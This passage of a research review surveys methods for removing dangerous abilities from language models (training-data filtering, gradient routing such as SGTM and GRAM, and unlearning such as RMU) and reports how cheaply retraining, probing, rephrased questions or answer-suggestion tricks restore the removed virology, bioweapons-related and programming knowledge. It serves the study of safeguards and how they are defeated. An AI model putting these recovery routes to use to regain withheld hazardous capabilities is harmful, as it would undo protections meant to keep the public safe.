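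These numbers are about a thousand times smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The models were smaller, but the difference in tests probably matters more. A model can lower its loss on medical articles by learning how such articles are written, long before it knows enough facts to pass an exam. Claims about how long a filter lasts can therefore be compared only if they use the same test.

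Glarou and Jaggi also trained the model to be worse at medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised its loss on some of the removed documents. At the largest model size, recovery then took 2.1 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with document filtering alone, but still only about twenty books' worth of text. The extra harm to biology was modest, with loss on the correct answers rising by 0.59 instead of 0.44.

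### Skills come back more easily than facts

Filtering may work less well on skills, since a model may learn most of a skill from other text. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) tested this with chess, where it is easy to check whether a model has followed the rules.

One study trained chess models on records of games in which nobody ever gave check, an attack on the king that the player must answer at once. It then tested them on the first check in new games. Among the legal replies, the models ranked the player's actual move first in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games. They had learned which replies are good without seeing an example, but they had not learned the rule that a check must be answered. A model that had never practised replying to check gave about half of its probability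 to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a model trained on ordinary games.

When the researchers put the missing practice back, the models learned the rule to a set level of competence with less than 1% of the training tokens that a new model needed, or 3% to 7.5% if the count includes some preparatory steps without the missing material. To check whether trained models simply learn anything quickly, the researchers also taught them a scrambled version of the rule. This version was no harder for a new model to learn, but the trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for it as for the real rule. The trained models evidently had most of the real skill before the practice was put back.

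The saving grew as the models improved at everything else. In a larger test, Marosi and Antal withheld nearly all text on the programming language Rust from a model with seven billion weights, and the model regained its ability in Rust in the same way. They conclude that filtering delays a capability, and that as the gap grows, it becomes easier to close. Similarly, Rathi and Radford's larger models fell further behind in medicine but needed a smaller share of the original training to catch up.

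Chess and Rust are favourable cases for this argument, because the reply to a check follows from how the pieces move and Rust resembles other programming languages. A laboratory skill that depends on unpublished failures has less in common with what ordinary text covers. The chess result is the better guide to dangerous abilities that are mostly ordinary skill in a new setting, which probably includes much of breaking into computers, while *Deep Ignorance* is the better guide to those that depend on obscure facts.

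### Facts supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use missing facts supplied in the prompt. With help from another AI model, they wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on the subject left out of the training data. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

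The researchers could prevent this by adding a second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal activations when the target subject comes up. Models with both safeguards failed to answer even when the prompt contained the answer. But every combination failed when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the abstract.

The test doesn't show that a filtered model could do expert work from a collection of papers. Finding the right abstract, noticing that two papers disagree and knowing what both leave out are harder than answering a question whose answer is on the page. A model with 6.9 billion weights would probably do badly at these tasks, with or without the filter. Today's leading models are much better at searching and at combining what they find, so filtering probably gives less protection now than it did in 2025 for any subject with a good public literature.

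Rathi and Radford argue that leaving a subject out of the training data helps defenders by giving a safety classifier more text to check. A model that has to look up the subject and work through it step by step produces far more text about it than one that answers from memory. This helps only if the company keeps the model's weights private.

### Filters in released models

Several developers mention filtering harmful text from the training data of released models, but at the time of their study, O'Brien and colleagues could find none that had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. OpenAI gave some detail about gpt-oss, the models whose weights it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company reused an earlier filter for weapons-related text, especially text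 about hazardous biology, and cut several biology datasets to about half their size.

The second measure, halving the biology data, made no visible difference. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose developers hadn't done this. After the researchers trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would suggest. Half of a large number of examples may still be plenty to learn from. The researchers didn't test the weapons filter separately, so the comparison provides little evidence about its effect.

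OpenAI also tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology by training it further and giving it a web browser. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the retrained model stayed below the company's "High" threshold, at which a model would significantly help a novice create a known biological threat. This result can't be attributed to the filter, because OpenAI placed its own o3 below the same threshold, and o3 beat the retrained gpt-oss on most of the company's biology tests.

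Developers of specialised biology models have filtered more precisely. Evo 2, a model that learned from genomes as a language model learns from text, was not trained on the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, write that ESM3-open became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly worse at predicting them in other proteins.

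Outside tests of these filters have been less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on the missing viral genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. Nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the lost ability returned. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also concludes that people may be able to recover harmful abilities in filtered biology models. It covers tests of both retraining and probing, which means reading an answer out of a model's internal activations. Where probing works, the filter has left some of the ability in place.

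Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, both with and without viral proteins in the training data. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting viral mutations, but 99% as much on other proteins. This separation is cleaner than any shown between medicine and biology. The filter's effect varied among viral families. Retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the largest filtered model's extra loss on viral proteins, and the filter changed almost nothing for some other families. Narrower filters mostly affected only the families they removed, so a developer could in principle withhold a few viruses and keep the rest.

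The separation didn't last under retraining. Even for the largest model, less than $80 of computing restored nearly all of the lost performance, though it slightly weakened the model's ability with non-viral proteins. Larger models needed a larger share of their original training to recover, the opposite of what Rathi and Radford found for text. Maiwald and colleagues also restored some of the ability without any viral data. They trained the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which closed 63% of the gap between its viral predictions and the unfiltered model's initial performance.

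The $80 doesn't cover finding the missing proteins, but that is easy because most are in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to such data as well as to the models. That would come too late for sequences that are already public, but it could still work for unpublished ones.

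## Confining a subject to removable parts of the network

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, so a company that wanted to offer virology to vetted vaccine researchers and withhold it from everyone else would have to train two models. The restricted one would still learn from any virology the filter missed. Gradient routing is meant to solve both problems. The model trains on all the text, but most of what it learns from virology goes into a small part of the network, which the developer can later delete.

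### Which weights learn from which text

After a model predicts a piece of text, the training program calculates how much the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly. This number is the weight's gradient, g. The program then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − η·g,

where η (eta) sets the size of the step. Ordinarily, every text changes nearly every weight, so what the model learns from virology papers mixes with everything else. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which weights learn from which text. In the simplest version, the program multiplies each gradient by a mask, m, that depends on both the weight and the text:

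new weight = old weight − η·m·g.

A weight learns as usual if m is 1 and stays unchanged if m is 0. For virology text, the developer sets m to 1 for a few designated weights and 0 for the rest. The whole network still takes part in the prediction, so the designated weights can build on the grammar and chemistry that the rest has learned.

The rest of the network must also learn to work without the designated weights. Suppose correct grammar requires a combined output of 10 from the two parts. If both learn from general text, the designated weights might contribute 4 and the rest 6, so deleting the designated weights would damage grammar as well as virology. If the program switches off the designated weights whenever the model reads general text, the rest must learn to supply the full 10. The developer can then delete the designated weights without harming grammar.

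In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud and colleagues tried this on a small model trained on children's stories, targeting stories about forests and trees. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the researchers acknowledged that their way of applying the masks "hurts performance a lot" and suggested masking the weights' own gradients instead.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues developed this improvement in December 2025 and called it Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. The earlier method blocked the learning signal on its way back through the network, which also distorted the gradients of weights that were supposed to learn. SGTM calculates every gradient normally and then discards the unwanted ones. It has a rule for each of three groups of text:

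| Text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target | All | Only the designated weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled as general | All but the designated weights, which the program sets to zero | Only the rest |

The unlabelled group is for text that a classifier can't confidently place.

The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they designated 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens. They labelled a random tenth of the other articles as general and left the rest unlabelled. For comparison, they trained one model without biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. The table shows how much less compute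 an unrestricted model would have needed to reach the same loss:

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering out all four subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

(The paper also gives the last figure as 6%. Negative figures are gains.)

SGTM removed the most biology. The difference between 95% and 99% is fivefold in terms of compute, since the first means matching an unrestricted model trained with a twentieth of the compute and the second means matching one trained with a hundredth. But SGTM also set back the neighbouring subjects far more than the narrower filter did. Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM offers the better trade-off because, at any given loss on the neighbouring subjects, its loss on biology was higher than with either filter. That comparison uses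 models from different points in training. A developer with a fixed budget would get the results in the table, and might prefer the narrower filter if preserving medicine matters more than removing the little biology that remains.

The removal was hard to reverse. The SGTM model had to train on 92 million tokens of biology text to match the unrestricted model's loss on biology, compared with 13 million for a model treated with the unlearning method RMU. The two filtered models took 85 million and 92 million. For scale, 92 million tokens is equal to about two-thirds of the text in Wikipedia's biology articles. Some of the biology did come back quickly, as SGTM's biology loss initially fell faster than that of filtered models with equally weak general knowledge, then followed the same path as the narrower filter's.

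In theory, SGTM also produces two models from one training run, a full one before deletion and a restricted one after it. In this experiment the full model was poor at biology, with a setback of 85%, because biology text could change so few of its weights. A looser version that let biology text change more of the network reduced the setback before deletion to 30%, and deletion then raised it to 88%.

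### Why missing labels do less harm

If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it like any other. Such mistakes do less harm under SGTM. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left a random fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable part, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories plus 965,000 tokens of Spanish. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. This share fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

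Cloud and colleagues saw signs of this effect, which they call absorption, in an earlier experiment. They confined learning about the word "California" to a single number in a model's activations. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", though the researchers had not assigned those words to it.

The likely explanation is that the designated weights learn from labelled examples, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct. Suppose that predicting a Spanish word requires an output of 10, and the designated weights already supply 9. The remaining error on an unlabelled Spanish story is then 1. If the push on each weight is proportional to the error, the rest of the network gets only a tenth of the push it would get without the designated weights. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish changed the designated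 weights much more, relative to their size, than it changed the rest. But the rest received nearly as strong a push from Spanish as from English, so the size of the push can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that its direction matters too.

SGTM tolerated missing labels better than filtering did, but the models it produced were usually worse at English. Filtering removed as much Spanish as SGTM only when every Spanish story was labelled, which no real classifier is likely to achieve. The missing labels were random, so the unlabelled stories were like the labelled ones. A real classifier tends to miss unusual documents, such as a long article on something else with a few sentences about a pathogen, and training on labelled documents may do less to prepare the designated weights for those.

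### One model with four switches

In July 2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, extended the idea to several subjects at once. AE Studio, the company where most of them work, developed the method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), with Anthropic. GRAM adds a small group of neurons for each subject to every layer of the network. The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code, with the rare programming language Lisp standing in for specialist code. The training data included about 40 million tokens of text on each subject and 16 billion tokens of general text.

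When the model trains on virology text, the general weights and the virology module predict it together. The module always learns from the text, and in this experiment the general weights learned from it half the time. (Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this by describing the general weights as frozen.) When the model trains on general text, the general weights always learn, and a randomly chosen module also takes part a fifth of the time.

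Both settings involve a compromise, which the researchers measured on a small model trained on children's stories. They report results as a compute ratio, the fraction of an unrestricted model's full training needed to reach the same performance. When the general weights never learned from the target topics, the ratio after deletion was 0.69 on those topics and 0.90 on general stories. When the general weights always learned from them, the ratios were 0.89 and 0.97. Letting the general weights learn from the target topics therefore improved performance on general stories but made the removal less complete.

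The other setting supports the point about grammar. When a module was always active on general text during training, the general weights came to depend on the modules, and deleting them all lowered the ratio on general stories to 0.79. When modules were never active on general text, the model did well without them (0.98) but worse with one switched on (0.87).

With four modules that can each be on or off, one training run gives sixteen configurations. Roland and colleagues compared five of them with models trained separately on filtered text, which took five times as much computing. They also tried two cheaper alternatives. One was an unlearning method called MaxEnt. The other used adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a finished model without changing it. In this case the finished model had learned only from general text, and each adapter then added one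 subject. The compute ratios for the story model were:

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matched filtering, while a little retraining undid nearly all of the unlearning. The removed topics still have high ratios because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires knowing ordinary English. The effect of removing a module is easier to see in the stories the model writes. Given an opening in which a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring outside, the model with its alien module wrote about a small glowing alien in the yard. Without the module, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

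On the four dual-use subjects, GRAM and the adapters both came close to matching filtering. They also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, though the test limited retraining to half a million tokens per subject, about 1.3% of what the original training had used.

### Modules or adapters

Adapters are the simpler option, since a developer can add them to a model that has already been trained on filtered text. But Roland and colleagues found two situations in which GRAM did better, the first of which was combining subjects. With all four modules on, GRAM predicted virology text as well as it did with only the virology module on, even though it had never been trained with that combination. Turning on all four adapters made performance worse in every subject. A hospital that needs only virology could therefore use either method, but a government laboratory that needs both virology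 and nuclear physics would do better with GRAM.

The researchers also tested the effect of missing labels by training models with 400 million weights after removing the labels from half of the data. Filtering and the adapter method had to treat the unlabelled text as general, so the main network learned from all the virology in it. GRAM kept every module switched on for unlabelled text and let every part of the network learn from it. After deletion, GRAM's compute ratio on the four subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. On general text, GRAM's ratio was 0.96, slightly worse than the 0.99 of the other two methods.

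This is a large advantage, and it agrees with what Shilov and colleagues found for SGTM. But it depends on how good the labels are. With complete labels, filtering did as well as GRAM. The missing labels were again random, and Roland and colleagues list non-random labeling mistakes as a subject for future research.

The shape of the removable part seems to matter little. The results hardly changed when the researchers used adapters in GRAM instead of groups of neurons, or groups of neurons in the adapter method. They depended on whether the subject was part of training from the start or was added afterwards. The researchers can't yet explain why GRAM combines subjects better, and they note that their main experiment, with little text on each subject, suited adapters.

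### Larger models fall further behind but still improve

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM and the adapters gave results close to filtering's at every size, and the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which a restricted model can learn from other text, while larger models learn more that is specific to the subject and so lose more when it is removed.

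Roland and colleagues point out that larger restricted models are still better at the subject in absolute terms, like the filtered models of Rathi and Radford. Suppose that an unrestricted model's loss on nuclear physics is 4·C^(−0.05), where C is its training compute. These made-up figures compare a small model with one that uses 1,000 times as much compute:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
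| Training compute | 1 | 1,000 |
| Loss without a restriction | 4.00 | 2.83 |
| Compute ratio after deletion | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Loss after deletion | 4.10 | 3.01 |

The restriction weakens the large model more, as measured by both the ratio and the loss. Yet the large model without its physics module is still far better at physics than the small model with nothing removed. To hold the restricted large model at the restricted small model's loss of 4.10, the ratio would have to fall as fast as compute rises, to 0.0006, so halving it is far from enough.

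Larger models resisted retraining better, but some of the added resistance comes from giving the attacker relatively less text to work with. The test used about half a million tokens per subject for every model size, which was over a fifth of the subject's original training text for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. This is a fair test of an attacker who can find only a fixed amount of text, but not of one who has access to much more.

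### What deletion leaves behind

Some knowledge of a subject belongs to other subjects too. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) argue in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* that complete isolation would be a mistake, because a model learns general abilities by combining many sources. They trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles. For each article, the model used the same shared neurons plus that article's own selection of 100 from a pool of 8,000. The model tended to store facts that appeared in only one article in that article's selection, and facts that appeared in several in the shared neurons.

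Switching off an article's selection made the model lose most of the facts found only in that article, but it kept those that other articles supported. It also kept some facts that had appeared nowhere else, apparently because it could infer them from the other articles. A model retrained without the article could infer them too. This is the right result for a publisher who wants one article removed, but it is less reassuring for a dangerous subject. The model would keep any fact that appears in many ordinary texts, or follows from them, unless the developer also removed those texts' contributions.

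Roland and colleagues acknowledge that some general abilities, such as knowledge of biology, may be so closely related to dual-use ones that nothing can separate them cleanly. GRAM is designed to reproduce the results of filtering, so it would also reproduce the damage to related abilities. Their results give little indication of how large that damage is, because they measured general performance on a broad mixture of web text, code and scientific papers, which could hide a large loss in immunology. The 38% setback that Shilov and colleagues found in subjects close to biology is a better guide, though it comes from a much smaller model.

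### Exam questions and later training

SGTM and GRAM have been tested only on how well models predict text. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would remain after the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on exams and later training. Its method, REX, works on finished mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. REX adds eight experts to each layer and trains the model further. Text on the target subject changes only the new experts, general text changes only the old ones, and the router learns to send the two kinds of text to different experts. The developer then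 deletes the new experts and applies a light round of unlearning to the rest.

On Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion weights, this lowered the score on WMDP-Bio, the test of knowledge related to bioweapons, from 83.2% to 32.4%. Guessing would score 25%. Deletion alone lowered it only to 62.9%, so the unlearning did more than half of the work. The researchers then fine-tuned several versions on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life sciences left out:

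| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio before fine-tuning | WMDP-Bio after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| Unlearning only | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| REX, fine-tuned without the new experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts, then deleted again | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the result in the last row, which applies to a developer who keeps the new experts in place during fine-tuning and deletes them just before release. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts, so the third row is closer to what would happen if they fine-tuned it. The score there, 63.0%, is almost identical to the score after deletion alone, and one of the other two models tested showed the same pattern. In both, fine-tuning seems to have undone the unlearning but not the effect of the deletion. In the third model, some of the unlearning survived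 as well.

The damage to other abilities was mostly in neighbouring subjects. Qwen3.5's score on the general exam MMLU fell by 5.2 points, from 82.4% for the original model to 77.2% after the experts were deleted. Jin and colleagues report that the deletion lowered the score by less than three points, but that figure compares two versions of the altered model. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the exam's questions and accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop. One of the models, Intern-S2, scored 68.2% on those ten subjects with REX, compared with 85.8% with unlearning alone. On all other subjects, the two scores were a point apart.

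## Removing a capability from a finished model

Filtering and gradient routing help only if a developer knows before training which subject to withhold. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model can train a new one, which may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, or try to remove the ability by unlearning. Unlearning is far cheaper because it takes fewer training steps. Wybitul and colleagues trained each model for 9,689 steps and used at most 100 for each unlearning run. But the effects of unlearning often wear off. In the REX experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions seemed to undo the unlearning in two of the three models, while the effects of deleting the added experts lasted.

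### Replacing knowledge with noise

Many studies of unlearning use a method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU trains the model so that one layer's activations resemble a fixed list of random numbers on text about the target subject and stay as they were on other text. Whenever the target subject comes up, the later layers receive noise, which they can't turn into an answer.

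Let h(x) be the chosen layer's activations on a text x in the altered model, and h₀(x) the activations in the original. In the notation of *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), slightly simplified, RMU minimises

L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²,

averaged over target texts x_f and texts to keep, x_r. The random direction is u, and c sets how far to push along it. The number α sets how much the method cares about the texts to keep. With α at 100, the value Wybitul and colleagues used, moving the activations on ordinary text by one unit adds as much to the loss as leaving those on target text ten units short of the noise.

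Wybitul and colleagues let RMU change weights in only three of their models' 16 layers. The other 13 kept whatever they had learned about biology, so the knowledge might be gone, or it might still be there with noise blocking it from the output. RMU's loss is equally low in both cases. Hiding the knowledge well may be enough for a company that keeps its weights private, but if the company publishes them, anyone can try to restore the model's access to it.

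### The first results

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU along with a test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to hazardous knowledge or closely related to it. Experts removed the questions they considered too sensitive. As a check, the researchers tested two models on 122 of the withheld biology questions. The models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

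Their first method, CUT, pushed activations in a direction meant to represent ignorance. They found this direction by telling the model that it was a novice in a subject, then that it was an expert, and subtracting one set of activations from the other. RMU uses a random direction instead. CUT lowered the scores of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity, on tests where guessing scores 25%. The model's score on the general exam MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

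The MMLU average changed little, but scores in virology and computer security, the two exam subjects closest to the targets, dropped steeply. Scores in college biology and computer science held up. Li and colleagues had used Wikipedia articles to preserve the model's other knowledge, because text closer to the targets tended to teach the model what they were trying to remove. This left the nearest subjects unprotected. They didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge, since they weren't sure the benefit would justify the harm to general abilities.

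Li and colleagues also had some evidence that the knowledge was gone, but later evidence indicates that much of it survived. In their tests, a simple classifier using the altered model's activations answered the questions only slightly better than chance. An automated search for a prompt that would extract the answer failed after 2,500 steps on the altered model but succeeded in fewer than 50 on the original, though they tried it on only one question per subject. Proud and Fram cite a 2024 study by Łucki and colleagues in which fine-tuning on unrelated data restored benchmark scores after RMU. The model can't have learned virology from unrelated data, so it must have retained much of that knowledge.

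### Pruning away programming

Pruning goes further than RMU, since it deletes parts of the network outright. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove programming from several open models by scoring each neuron n:

score(n) = average size of n's activation on code / average size of n's activation on other text.

The researchers deleted the highest-scoring 2% of neurons, recalculated the scores in case other neurons had taken over the same function, and repeated the process. In the largest model, OPT-6.7B, accuracy at predicting code had fallen by about 35% by the time accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%. Reducing code accuracy by about 80% also reduced general accuracy by 20%, which few developers would accept. Separating Python from other code was harder than separating code from general text.

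Programming was easier to separate in OPT than in Pythia, a model of similar size. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect the reason is dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons. They had expected dropout to make abilities less separable, because a network trained this way needs backups for the neurons that are switched off. The explanation is tentative because the two model families also differ in other ways. Pochinkov and Schoots didn't test how easily retraining would restore the lost ability.

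Other experiments tried to separate programming from mathematics. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025), pruning could remove mathematics and keep programming. But when the researchers tried the reverse, the model produced nonsense after losing just 0.01% of its neurons. They think the two skills share neurons. But a second method in the same paper removed the target skills with negligible effects on the others. Another method, described in *Reveal and Release* (2025), cut a model's score on a Python test to zero while preserving its mathematics. The earlier failure was therefore due more to pruning than to any overlap between the skills. However, a score of zero on ordinary test questions doesn't show that the skill is gone, because the model may only have stopped using it.

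### Facts that come back in other questions

Rewording a question can show whether a model's knowledge has been deleted or only hidden. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small Llama model forget 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster. A direct question is "How many seconds after liftoff did the shuttle break apart?" The reversed question is "Which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" An indirect question describes the disaster without naming it. A fact counts as forgotten only if no rewording of the question reveals it.

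The original model revealed 92% of the facts in answer to direct questions, and after RMU it revealed 4%. Adding indirect questions raised the figure to 80%, and reversed questions revealed every fact.

The results depended heavily on the choice of training examples. The model originally answered 44% of questions about the shuttle Challenger that had nothing to do with the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. With an older set of examples, four of the six methods left it unable to answer any of them. Peleg and colleagues then built a set with many closely related facts to keep. Switching to the new set reduced the share of target facts still recoverable after one method, NPO, from 96% to 12%. RMU still left all of them recoverable. The researchers' own method, JensUn++, left none recoverable, and accuracy on the facts to keep was 50.5%, compared with 51.1% originally.

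This is a good result for people who want a model to stop discussing a private matter. It is weaker evidence of deletion, because JensUn++ trains the model to say that it can't answer. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes the general point that a model can stop giving an answer while its internal activations still reveal it.

Proud and Fram, of the AI company Reflection, found a similar gap in November 2026. They wanted a method that could remove one ability from a finished model, withstand attempts to restore that ability and leave related skills intact. They tested existing methods on models with up to eight billion weights, using geography, film directors and the programming language Perl as harmless stand-ins. No method met all three conditions.

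For geography, the researchers tried RMU with 24 different settings. When they edited the deepest layer, the model's accuracy at ranking the correct place name above wrong ones fell to between 47% and 60%. But when they asked about each place separately, as a yes-or-no question, the model gave the correct place the highest probability of "yes" for every fact. All 24 settings also did more damage elsewhere than the researchers had decided to allow.

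They also trained a model to refuse geography questions, and it refused all 159 in the test. But when a much smaller model suggested possible answers and the right one was among them, the restricted model picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the unaltered model. An attacker would have gained nothing here, because over all 159 facts the smaller model's most common suggestion was right slightly more often than the restricted model's choice. Suggesting the right answer would be harder for knowledge that small models lack, but someone who had narrowed a problem to a few options could still use the restricted model to choose among them.

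### What the nearest subjects lose

The original WMDP test has no separate questions on harmless subjects close to its targets, so Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, wrote some. They also recorded the highest target score that they could get by trying to trick each altered model. These are the biology results, in per cent, for Llama-3-8B:

| Method | Target | Target, after the most successful trick | General exam (MMLU) | Safe neighbouring questions |
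|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | not tested | 60.1 | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 48 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 38 |

RMU and SimNPO look equally good in the first column, but tricks recovered most of what SimNPO had suppressed and almost nothing of what RMU had. Diamant and colleagues take this as a sign that RMU erases knowledge more thoroughly. On this model, though, RMU also lowered the general exam score by a third and brought the neighbouring score down to about chance. The tricks may have recovered so little because RMU had left the model with trouble answering questions in general.

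The result for Zephyr-7B is more worrying for anyone who relies on general exams. RMU lowered its MMLU score only from 58.7% to 57.6%, but its score on the neighbouring biology questions fell from 98% to 47%. An AI model wrote these questions, 100 for each field, and human experts checked only the ones on cybersecurity. The unaltered models answered nearly all of them correctly, so the altered models had lost the ability to answer questions that had been easy for them.

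### The sudden loss of Perl

Proud and Fram tried to make Qwen3-8B worse at programming in Perl without harming its Python or Bash. They had it attempt 33 problems four times each and ran the programs it wrote. To count as clean, a removal had to cut the share of working Perl programs by a little over half, while lowering the shares for Python and Bash by no more than ten percentage points each and raising loss on general text by no more than 0.05.

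One closely watched run applied RMU to all 36 layers. The model solved 94% of the Perl problems at first and got worse slowly for hundreds of training steps. Then, between steps 367 and 373, the share it solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4%. A developer who tested the model every ten steps could easily miss the right point to stop.

Part of this drop may have occurred because a program usually works only if every part of it is right, so a fairly small loss of reliability in each part can make many more programs fail. That probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because in pilot runs the broad edits led to answers that were cut short or empty. The model may have been losing its ability to write any answer, not just Perl.

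The probability that the model gave to correct Perl was not a reliable warning. When it had fallen by the same amount, the model had lost only 8–15% of its working programs under one method, but under another, RepNoise, the loss jumped in a single step from 55–64% to 76–93%. Later checks of RepNoise found that Bash performance had dropped by 20 to 25 points.

When the researchers edited a single layer, Perl got worse gradually, the failed programs still looked like Perl, and all five runs reached the goal within the limits. Editing more layers succeeded in at most two of five runs. However, the researchers had picked the single layer after seeing pilot results, and the runs differed in more than the number of layers, so it isn't clear that editing fewer layers is better in general. Facts about film directors were somewhat easier to remove, and every choice of layers worked in at least two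 of five runs.

Training on eight examples was enough to restore at least half of the lost performance in all five of the clean single-layer edits. Eight examples are too few to teach a model a programming language, so the model must have kept most of what it needed, whether that was Perl itself or a general programming ability that it could apply to Perl.

The broad edits had the opposite problem. When Proud and Fram tried to stop five all-layer runs at the right moment, three damaged Bash too much before Perl performance had fallen far enough. They then added Bash to the material the method was supposed to protect, but all five new runs damaged Bash first. The added protection evidently didn't solve the problem, though the two sets of runs weren't matched closely enough to show that it made things worse.

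### Edits that rounding can erase

Rounding can also weaken gentle edits, because developers usually train with precise numbers and release weights in a coarser format to save memory. In the format Proud and Fram used, the possible values near 0.0123 are about 0.00006 apart. If unlearning moves a weight by less than half that, rounding puts it back where it started. In early tests of two methods, the effect on Perl was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved model than during training. Rounding can also weaken an attempt to restore an ability, but only a very gentle one, so it offers no real protection.

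Stronger compression makes this worse. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calculates that when unlearning spreads its changes over all eight billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B and stays within a limit on damage, the typical change is about 380 times too small to survive compression to four bits per weight. The paper's method, MANSU, looks for the layers that contribute most to the target answers, changes only weights there, and enlarges any change that compression would erase. In the biology test, compression lowered the target score by a further four points instead of restoring it. The general exam score stayed within three points of the original, slightly missing the paper's two-point limit.

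Sadhu and colleagues also measured how much the parts responsible for the target answers had changed. The measure was 1.14 for the parts they had chosen and 0.74 for a random selection of the same size, so the choice helped, but the random selection still achieved about two-thirds as much. Surviving compression is also a much easier test than surviving further training, which can move the weights in whatever direction restores the ability.

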